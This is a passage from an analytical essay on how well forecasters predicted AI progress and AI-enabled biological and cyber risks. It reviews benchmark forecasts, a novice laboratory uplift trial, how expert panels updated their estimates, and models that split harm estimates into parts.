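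| Forecast | Who and when | Probability or median | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | LEAP experts, Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
| METR's 80% time horizon at end of 2026 | LEAP experts and superforecasters, Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 and 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| A bot wins the summer Metaculus Cup | Metaculus users, July 2026 | 15% | A bot won on 5 September |
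| AI solves a Millennium problem in 2026 | Top forecasters, summer 2026 | About 5% | Navier–Stokes, 8 September |
| Someone solves a further one in 2026 | Superforecasters, after Navier–Stokes | 10% | Riemann, 20 November |
| Date of a Riemann proof | Metaculus users, Nov 2026 | 2035 | 20 November 2026 |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI in 2026 | Ryan Greenblatt | 1.15–1.3 times | About 1.9 times at Anthropic, from all causes |

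### Forecasts that were closer

The Epoch AI post *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of them found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
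| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to high | 30% chance | Yes |
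| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The first three medians were close or slightly too high. The largest errors were on questions that matter more to a forecasting tree about harm. Forecasters underestimated AI's hacking ability by 20 points, partly because some didn't extend the existing trend and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. They also doubted that AI would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. AI systems had also matched experts on a virology test years before most forecasters expected.

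Half of these respondents thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But those who expected this later did at least as well in the survey, so a belief in short timelines doesn't explain the good results. The survey's one-year horizon probably helped, since the 2022 tournament asked about scores two or more years away.

Earlier records are also mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an expert survey about 32 AI milestones and judged the forecasts "just right" overall, though it noted that it is hard to say exactly when AI first reached a milestone. An Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

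### When the criteria lag behind the ability

Some forecasts could turn out to be correct under their written rules even if AI gains the ability earlier than forecast. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, as *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains. The institute's rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The only previous prize came seven years after publication.

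A proof from autumn 2026 can't meet the two-year rule before autumn 2028. Mayland's 2% will therefore probably score very well, even though AI systems had the ability more than a year before the deadline. According to the International Business Times (*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), the institute hasn't decided whether to award the Riemann prize at all, and its president said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

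The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has different conditions, requiring that the AI system work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. Its median forecast in mid-2026 was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. On an older question, *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*, posted by the user isinlor in 2020, forecasters in late 2025 gave a 38% chance that the next problem solved would be solved by AI. They considered an AI solution quite plausible, so the surprise in 2026 was mostly about the date.

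Criteria can also exclude an event very similar to the one people had in mind. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

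The same care applies to the 2030 nodes in McCaslin and colleagues' conditional trees study. As of early December 2026, there is no good basis for counting any of them as met:

- **AI systems buying goods.** An assistant that buys what its user asked for may not count as buying without human involvement.
- **Deceptive AI.** A lab's public report could be enough, but a model misleading someone in a test might not fit the study's definition of deception.
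- **Extinction-level viruses.** Only the expert panel's vote can settle this one.
- **People losing control of their affairs.** AI systems would have to impose one of the five restrictions on the scale that the criteria require.

All of these nodes have four years left. Counting a near miss as a "yes" now would also spoil the later check on whether forecasters change their estimates of extinction risk as much as they said they would.

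### One large error or a faulty method

Forecasters disagree about what the misses mean. Some of the experts Astral Codex Ten describes see no special problem. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and AI abilities tend to rise together, so the misses from 2022 to 2026 may be one large error. On this view, progress could just as easily fall short of the next set of forecasts.

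Others blame the method good forecasters usually use, which is to start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for present circumstances. This works in most fields but may do badly in AI, where people who reasoned from a broad theory, such as the idea that more computing power brings steady gains, have often done better.

The reasons people gave in LEAP's survey partly support the second view. Many who gave low probabilities for a Millennium problem pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. Those who gave high probabilities mostly ignored that rate, and often cited fast progress on mathematics tests or a claim by Google DeepMind's chief executive that a solution was close. But many who gave low probabilities also mentioned the two-year rule, so their answers don't show how much they would have trusted the historical rate without it.

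The number of misses can be misleading. Suppose forecasters give each of twenty milestones a 10% chance, and all twenty happen. Either they were well calibrated and unlucky, or they should have said 50%.

If the milestones are independent, each one is five times as likely under the second explanation (50% / 10%). Together they favour it by:

5^20 ≈ 95 trillion to one

Now suppose that all twenty milestones depend only on whether AI progress is fast, so that either all of them happen or none do. The chance that all twenty happen is then 10% under the first explanation and 50% under the second. That favours the second by only five to one, the same as a single miss would. Someone who initially put a 20% chance on the forecasters being badly calibrated should raise it to about 56%, rather than to near certainty as they should if the milestones were independent.

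Real milestones are somewhere in between. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, then n forecasts are worth roughly this many independent ones for estimating the average error:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With twenty forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9.

This defence works best for forecasts made at the same time. Forecasters who have already seen one surprise can allow for it in their next forecast, and then the chain rule applies. Forecasters put the chance of an AI solution to a Millennium problem in 2026 at about 5%, and those who knew about the first solution put the chance of a further one at 10%. If both forecasts were well calibrated, the chance of both events was 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Fast progress made both events more likely, but that doesn't excuse the forecasters' errors, because the second forecast should already have accounted for it.

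The 0.5% somewhat overstates the case, because people are discussing these two questions for their surprising answers. A fair test would include every question from the same period, including those where progress was slower than expected. Still, forecasters repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress on prominent questions despite several years of feedback, which is hard to explain as one piece of bad luck. The method probably has a fault, at least for forecasts that rely heavily on historical rates.

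Nobody has worked out how large a correction to make. The Forecasting Research Institute's staff say that asking an AI forecaster to assume a fast-progress view doesn't help, because the forecaster just raises every AI-related probability without working through the implications. People can also overcorrect. Mowshowitz says a prediction market did so after the Riemann proof, when its probability that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 jumped from 5% to over 50%.

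### What late forecasts do to a tree

A company that plans to have its safeguards ready by the median forecast date for reaching a capability threshold will be late half the time, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. It will be late more often if forecasts also tend to predict dates later than the actual ones.

The median can also move faster than a company can prepare. According to Mowshowitz, the forecaster Eli Lifland moved a median date for an AI system that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works with Lifland at the AI Futures Project, had given progress this fast only about a 4% chance. A three-year safety programme starting in early 2027 would finish around the old median but far too late for the new one. Mowshowitz adds that a plan should still work if the crucial events don't come in 2027.

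Planning for an earlier date in the forecast's range gives some protection against being late. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms most top professionals at non-physical work. If that happens, the expert's median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Preparing for 2039 instead of 2050 would still leave roughly a one-in-five chance (80% × 25%) of being late. That figure doesn't account for any tendency to forecast late.

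A forecast that puts a threshold too late also distorts other estimates in the tree. In the invented power-grid example, the forecaster gave the threshold a 20% chance by the end of 2028, which led to a 4% baseline risk. If the true chance is 50% and nothing else changes, the baseline is 50% × 10% plus 50% × 2.5%, or 6.25%. The relative risk falls from 2.5 to 1.6, even though the risk after the threshold is still 10%. If developers also fail to pause because they expected more time to agree on it, the risk after the threshold is 15% and the baseline is 8.75%, more than double the original estimate.

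Forecasters should also reconsider what a threshold means when it is reached early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, described the Riemann hypothesis as the mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skills needed to prove it don't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. If a system can reach a threshold without the broader abilities forecasters assumed it would need, they should lower their estimate of the resulting harm. But an early arrival also leaves less time to build defences, which is a reason to raise that estimate.

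## Forecasts of biological harm once a threshold is reached

Biology offers the most complete check so far on a forecast of harm that assumes AI has reached a capability threshold. In early 2025, forecasters estimated how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI systems did well on a difficult virology test. A system reached that level within months. Another team then measured how much AI helped beginners in a real laboratory. A second panel of forecasters estimated the risk before and after seeing the results, and its estimates barely changed.

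### The 2025 survey

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to an article on the site Wish Pittsburgh. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which tests in the first quarter of 2026 showed that AI systems had reached a given level of ability.

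One scenario assumed that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. The test's developers worked with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

| What the experts assumed | Median annual risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 0.3% |
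| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3% a year means about one such epidemic every 330 years, and 1.5% means one every 67. In a summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave similar answers and that some other capabilities raised the estimate by about as much.

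The order of the second and third rows is surprising because the median forecast was slightly lower for the influenza scenario than for the test score. A test score is only indirect evidence that AI could help somebody make a virus, while the influenza scenario assumes that it could help half of all non-experts do so, so the risk should be clearly higher. The difference is too small to mean much, but the similarity suggests that many experts treated each scenario as a general sign of dangerous AI. They may not have worked out what each ability would let someone do. Models such as the one in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* are meant to make that step explicit.

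The last row combines two kinds of safeguard. Developers would keep the weights of their leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The influenza scenario adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, or about 90% of the increase. They also bring the risk close to the baseline in a milder scenario, where AI enables 10% of non-experts.

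These measures are a form of escalation, not a pause, so the experts in effect predicted that a pause would add little once the safeguards were in place. That prediction depends on how well untried measures would work. Like the earlier forecasts about a pause, these forecasts may also partly reflect how careful governments would have to be to pass such laws.

### How likely the threshold could have been

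The baseline and the 1.5% together limit how likely one person could have thought the threshold was. Let c be AI matching the top team by the first quarter of 2026. P(U) must be at least P(c) × P(U | c), so:

P(c) ≤ P(U) / P(U | c) = 0.3% / 1.5% = 20%

A figure of exactly 20% would put the entire baseline risk on the branch where AI matched the virologists and none on the other branch. That is hard to believe, because laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists don't depend on AI. A sensible figure would therefore be well below 20%.

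| Chance that AI matches the team | Implied risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.17% |
| 15% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 0% |

The limit applies only to a single person who holds both estimates, since the medians of a group can break it.

Judged by POM, the threshold was an excellent event to watch. For someone who gave it a 10% chance, its POM would be about 7.5%, which is higher than the superforecasters' average for any node in McCaslin and colleagues' study, although the ultimate question there was extinction.

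### The threshold came years early

Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. Williams and colleagues then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, to compare AI systems with teams of virologists. They found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The model scored 43.8%, while individual experts averaged 22.1%, and it outscored 94% of them on questions in their own specialities, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*.

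AI had probably also reached another of the thirteen thresholds, which was giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats. By May 2026, the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the virology test, according to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

A coherent forecaster who learned only that AI had matched the team should have raised their estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%. In practice, they would also have learned that they had misjudged the speed of AI progress by at least five years. That could justify an estimate above 1.5%, because much more capable systems would probably follow before 2028, or one below it if the test turned out to require less general ability than they had assumed.

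### A trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI can help inexperienced people do laboratory work, something a high score on a written test doesn't show. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while the other 76 had only the internet. The people judging the results didn't know who was in which group. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain the outcome.

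The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which together served as a proxy for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This is only weak evidence that AI didn't help, and no evidence that it made people worse. Hong and colleagues put the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate. They had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, but far fewer people succeeded. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the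 result.

AI looked more helpful on individual tasks and steps. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It is still the trial's most informative estimate of the effect's size, and it suggests that AI helps modestly.

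People in the AI group wrote an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. On the one task with enough successes to check, people who used AI more did no better. Between the second week and the last, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that bad advice was common. Many people whose failure had seemed to come from a lack of hands-on skill had started from a plan that couldn't have worked. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so a trial with current systems could find a larger effect.

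Any increase in biological harm after a threshold is reached might not be large, since better advice from AI doesn't remove the need for practical skill. Professional researchers also use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

The trial has other limits as a guide to risk. Success was easier for participants than it would be for a real attacker, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, set anything up or combine the tasks into a complete project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, or be better at using AI. The trial also included no trained scientists, who might gain more from AI because they can recognise bad advice.

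METR (2026) published reflections on the trial by one of its authors, who thinks it shows that the risk from AI in biology was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but warns that such trials may underestimate what people can eventually do with a model. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running, so the author proposes a new trial about every six months. This trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark, so the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials.

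### What forecasters had expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before the results came in. The table shows their median forecasts of how many people would complete all three core tasks. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

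| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters' medians were closest to both success rates, virologists' were furthest away, and biosecurity experts' were in between. Experienced virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The ranking of the groups held in more than 75% of random resamples of the forecasters, but none of the reported differences between groups was statistically significant. One trial is also weak evidence for preferring one kind of forecaster.

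The virologists' forecasts look better when compared as ratios. They implied that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4, so the virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how well beginners would do with or without AI. We can't tell from the trial who was right about the ratio, because its confidence interval includes all of the forecasts. The evidence on the success rate with AI is much clearer. If that rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people should have succeeded, but only four did.

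Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match the virologists on the test and overestimated how well beginners would do with AI in the laboratory. They expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but it had done so by April 2025. They also expected about 25% of beginners to succeed with AI in the summer of 2025, but only about 5% did. After seeing this, the median forecaster predicted a success rate of 7% if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The 2030 figure may prove too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues have since found that the models' advice has improved.

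Some of the gap between how well AI performs and what people can do with it appears even outside the laboratory. Beginners using AI averaged 28% on the virology test, according to the Hindustan Times, about half of what the latest models score by themselves. The beginners may have used older models, which would explain part of the difference.

So forecasters can't correct for their mistakes just by moving every AI forecast earlier, because that would have improved the forecasts of the test score but worsened the forecasts of the trial. A tree that uses the test score as a substitute for practical help can put the threshold too late and also overestimate the harm that follows.

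### Whether beliefs moved as the forecasts implied

Parry and colleagues also asked their panel to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak, including an accidental one, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. AI had already passed the virology threshold when they asked. Later, they asked how different results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 would change the estimate.

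| Panel | Assumption | Median risk for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, early 2025 | None | 0.3% |
| Experts, early 2025 | AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| Second panel, before the trial results | None | 0.3% |
| Second panel, after the results | None | 0.2% |
| Second panel | 5% of beginners with AI succeed in a repeat trial | 0.3% |
| Second panel | 25% succeed, against 5% without AI | 0.7% |
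| Second panel | 50% succeed | 1.3% |

The second panel's initial forecast was 0.3%, the level expected if beliefs had not changed. The change in beliefs implied by the 2025 survey would have put it near 1.5%.

The panels contained different people, but experts and superforecasters had given similar answers in 2025, so a different mix of the two is unlikely to explain the difference between the panels' forecasts. Random variation is an even less likely explanation. A quarter of the second panel gave 0.005% or less, and three-quarters gave 1% or less. A random sample of 77 people would almost never give such low answers if at least half the field thought the risk was 1.5% or more. However, neither panel was a random sample, and the second may have attracted more sceptics.

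The result is more puzzling because the second panel's question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the estimate.

The use of medians cannot explain it either. A median of 1.5% means that at least half of the experts gave a probability of 1.5% or more if AI matched the team. If those experts had all later adopted their own conditional estimates, the new median would have been at least 1.5%, whatever the others did.

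New safeguards could explain part of the difference. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. In the 2025 survey, safeguards reduced the estimate in the influenza scenario to 0.4%, close to the second panel's 0.3%. But that scenario assumed private weights and mandatory DNA screening in the major economies, and developers still publish the weights of some capable models. The new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA, listed in November 2026 in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, came too late to affect the panel's answers.

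The difference between conditional and causal forecasts, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes as a known flaw of conditional forecasting, doesn't explain why the estimate failed to rise. Someone who learns that a condition is true, and learns nothing else important, should adopt their conditional estimate whether or not the condition causes the harm.

The most likely explanation is that the test score was weaker evidence of danger than the experts in the survey had assumed. Those who thought the threshold was years away probably pictured AI systems that were also far more useful in every other way. The second panel could see what the systems that passed the test were like, and its members gave a risk of 1.3% only on the assumption that half of beginners succeeded in a laboratory, which is much stronger evidence of danger than a test score. If this is right, the 1.5%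 was reasonable at the time but is a poor estimate of the risk that followed from the threshold.

The trial is a cleaner test of how forecasters change their estimates, because many of the same people answered twice. Of the 77 forecasters, 65 responded again after three months. Once they knew the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

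The group was right to lower its risk forecast, but its other answers suggest it should have lowered it further. Across the three hypothetical results, forecast risk rises by a little over 0.2 percentage points for each extra ten percentage points of success. At that rate, someone who expected 27% of the AI group to succeed should have started at about 0.7% and dropped to 0.3%, a fall of more than half, whereas the actual median fell by a third. This comparison is rough because the rate comes from questions about a future trial with newer models.

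Extrapolating to a trial in which no beginners succeed gives a risk of about 0.2%. The panel apparently thought most of the current risk comes from sources other than beginners with AI, such as accidents or trained scientists. This would also explain why nearly half of its members didn't change their estimates after a trial that tested only beginners.

Differences between forecasters were far larger than any of these changes. Before the results, the upper quartile of the second panel's estimates was 200 times the lower quartile, whereas reaching the virology threshold was expected to multiply the risk by five. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's estimates as well as the trial results, so some may have moved towards the group without finding the evidence persuasive. The outcome in 2028 won't show who was right, since a year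 without an epidemic is very likely whether the risk is 0.3% or 1.5%.

### Broader forecasts from 2026

Later surveys have used broader conditions and harms. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 1% chance of this by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%.

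In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. That assumes far more than a good score on one virology test, yet forecasters again put the risk five times higher. The questions differ too much to compare directly, but forecasters may be choosing a multiple that feels suitably large without adjusting it much for how much the condition assumes. For 2030, the multiple was about twelve, with the risk rising from 0.08% to 1%.

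The 272 experts in an MIT survey gave a much higher figure, putting the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 above 10% even with cost-effective safeguards, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The definition of a catastrophe included $100 billion in losses and severe damage to democracy or privacy. A costly cyberattack with no deaths would therefore count, so the figure can't be compared with an estimate for epidemics.

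AI systems now also make conditional forecasts of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that combines forecasts from four leading models, including forecasts about human-caused epidemics. In September 2026, each model predicted the highest score any AI system would have on a general capabilities index six months later. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own predictions, their combined estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This is smaller than the experts' fivefold rise, which makes sense because the assumption is much less surprising.

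In March 2027, the institute will be able to compare the dashboard's new estimates with what its earlier ones implied for the score AI systems have actually reached. The wording can stay the same, which would remove one problem with comparing the two biology panels. But the models making the forecasts will probably have changed, because the dashboard always uses the highest-scoring ones.

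## Splitting a harm estimate into parts and finding the weak ones

The biology forecasters gave the risk after a threshold as a single number. When such a number turns out to be wrong, it's hard to tell which part of the reasoning was at fault. The alternative is to split the harm into smaller estimates and multiply them. For deliberate attacks, a common version is:

Expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

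The first three inputs give the expected number of successful attacks in a year. When that number is far below one, it roughly equals the probability of a successful attack that year. Crossing a capability threshold matters because it changes some of the inputs. For example, an AI system that teaches beginners might raise the chance of success, while one that works unattended might raise the number of attempts. Researchers can look for evidence on each input separately, and people who disagree about the total can find which inputs they disagree on.

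### A biological model with six inputs

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report by Luca Righetti of the research non-profit GovAI, applies this method to a scenario in which one person or a very small group causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The threshold is met if both a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points and a panel of judges rates attack plans made with AI's help as satisfactory.

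GovAI's web summary of the report gives a rise in the annual risk of such an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%. In the full report, those figures are the median answers of eleven reviewers, and Righetti's own estimate is a rise from 0.15% to about 1%. The table shows the model's six inputs, with values for science graduates without AI, and the last column is Righetti's own grade for the evidence.

| Input | Estimate | What it rests on | Grade |
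|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 20 million | US statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world | High |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 1% | A survey, an earlier panel of 12 experts, and error rates in other skilled work such as surgery | Low |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 26% | Past terrorist plots and other crimes, adjusted by judgement | Medium |
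| Share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | A few historical cases, weighed by judgement | Low |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | A guess informed by private talks with experts | Low |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Records of natural epidemics | High |

None of these rested on a trial, because nobody had published one. The later trial with beginners bears only indirectly on the second input.

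Some of the inputs come from multiplying other estimates. The survey behind the laboratory estimate asked how long people attempting an attack would keep trying and how likely they were to succeed after that long. In the median answers, 63% of the graduates' expected successes came from people who persisted for at least a year. AI could therefore raise the overall success rate by much only if it helped people who give up sooner. The 20% chance of an epidemic is based on three guesses (40%, 50% and 80%), but their product is 16%.

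The estimate of how many people would try is especially weak. Two comparable cases in 30 years suggest a rate of 0.01 per million people a year, while attempts to assassinate US presidents suggest about 0.1. Righetti chose a figure between them. The surveyed experts and superforecasters gave answers for science graduates that ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million, and Righetti treated these as an upper limit because some seemed unreasonably high. That may well be right, but the estimate still depends on one person's view of which comparison fits.

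Even the deaths estimate, which has a high grade, depends on how the model treats rare disasters. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people cuts the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

### How much of the rise comes from the threshold

Righetti ran the model separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, science graduates and everyone else. Multiplying the central estimates gives these annual risks:

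| Group | Without AI | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology doctorates | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.16% | 1.14% |

These totals are close to the 0.15% and 1.05% from Righetti's simulations. Before the threshold, about three-quarters of the risk comes from the smallest and most skilled group. Afterwards, most of it comes from science graduates.

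The trial result in the threshold accounts for only part of the sevenfold rise. If the graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the total rises to 0.47%, about three times the baseline. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI also doubles the success rate of people with doctorates, raises everyone else's tenfold, and doubles the share of people without doctorates who would try. These guesses are plausible, since AI that helps graduates would probably help others too, but the trial wouldn't test them. The other half of the threshold, on planning, doesn't change any number in the model, because Righetti assumes that better plans roughly cancel out the lower natural ability of the people AI brings in.

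The eleven reviewers were six experts and five superforecasters. Their medians were fairly close to Righetti's, but they had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and may have anchored on them. Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input didn't overlap. Righetti's 90% range for the risk after the threshold runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate for a world without the threshold.

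### Cyber models built on benchmark scores

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to link benchmark scores directly to the inputs. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with one step of a criminal group's attack on a large company, the development and deployment of malicious software. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI. Experts looked at five tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench, which the fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI could solve.

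The team invited twenty experts, and seven stayed to the end of the two-hour workshop. It excluded two of the seven for misunderstanding the question. The remaining five thought the AI systems of the time would raise the chance of success to 30–35%, and a system able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

Much of that last range comes from a split between two discussion groups. These are the five experts' answers for the fourth task, which took the fastest team about four hours:

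| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so AI that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought competition puzzles are tidy and separate, while real malicious software involves many connected problems. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 points to 25. The five answers are therefore less informative than five independent ones. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't resolve the disagreement, and recommend tests closer to real use, such as uplift trials.

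The larger project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of actors, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage. The values without AI come from threat reports, past cases and expert review. This evidence is patchy because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks.

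Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The model had ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had up to 50 estimates to make, in two rounds.

The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about chances of success. For quantities, the differences also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Some of this is expected, because probabilities can't exceed 100% but quantities have no upper limit. The experts also varied in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. They would normally be expected to give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, depending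 on the expert. One expert's estimate of an input with AI was a third of the baseline value without AI, which they had apparently ignored. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

For the other eight models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. On the ransomware model, where the team could compare them with people, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because one AI model played all of them. AI estimates may not always be lower than human ones. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI ratings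 of scenarios had a positive bias compared with people's.

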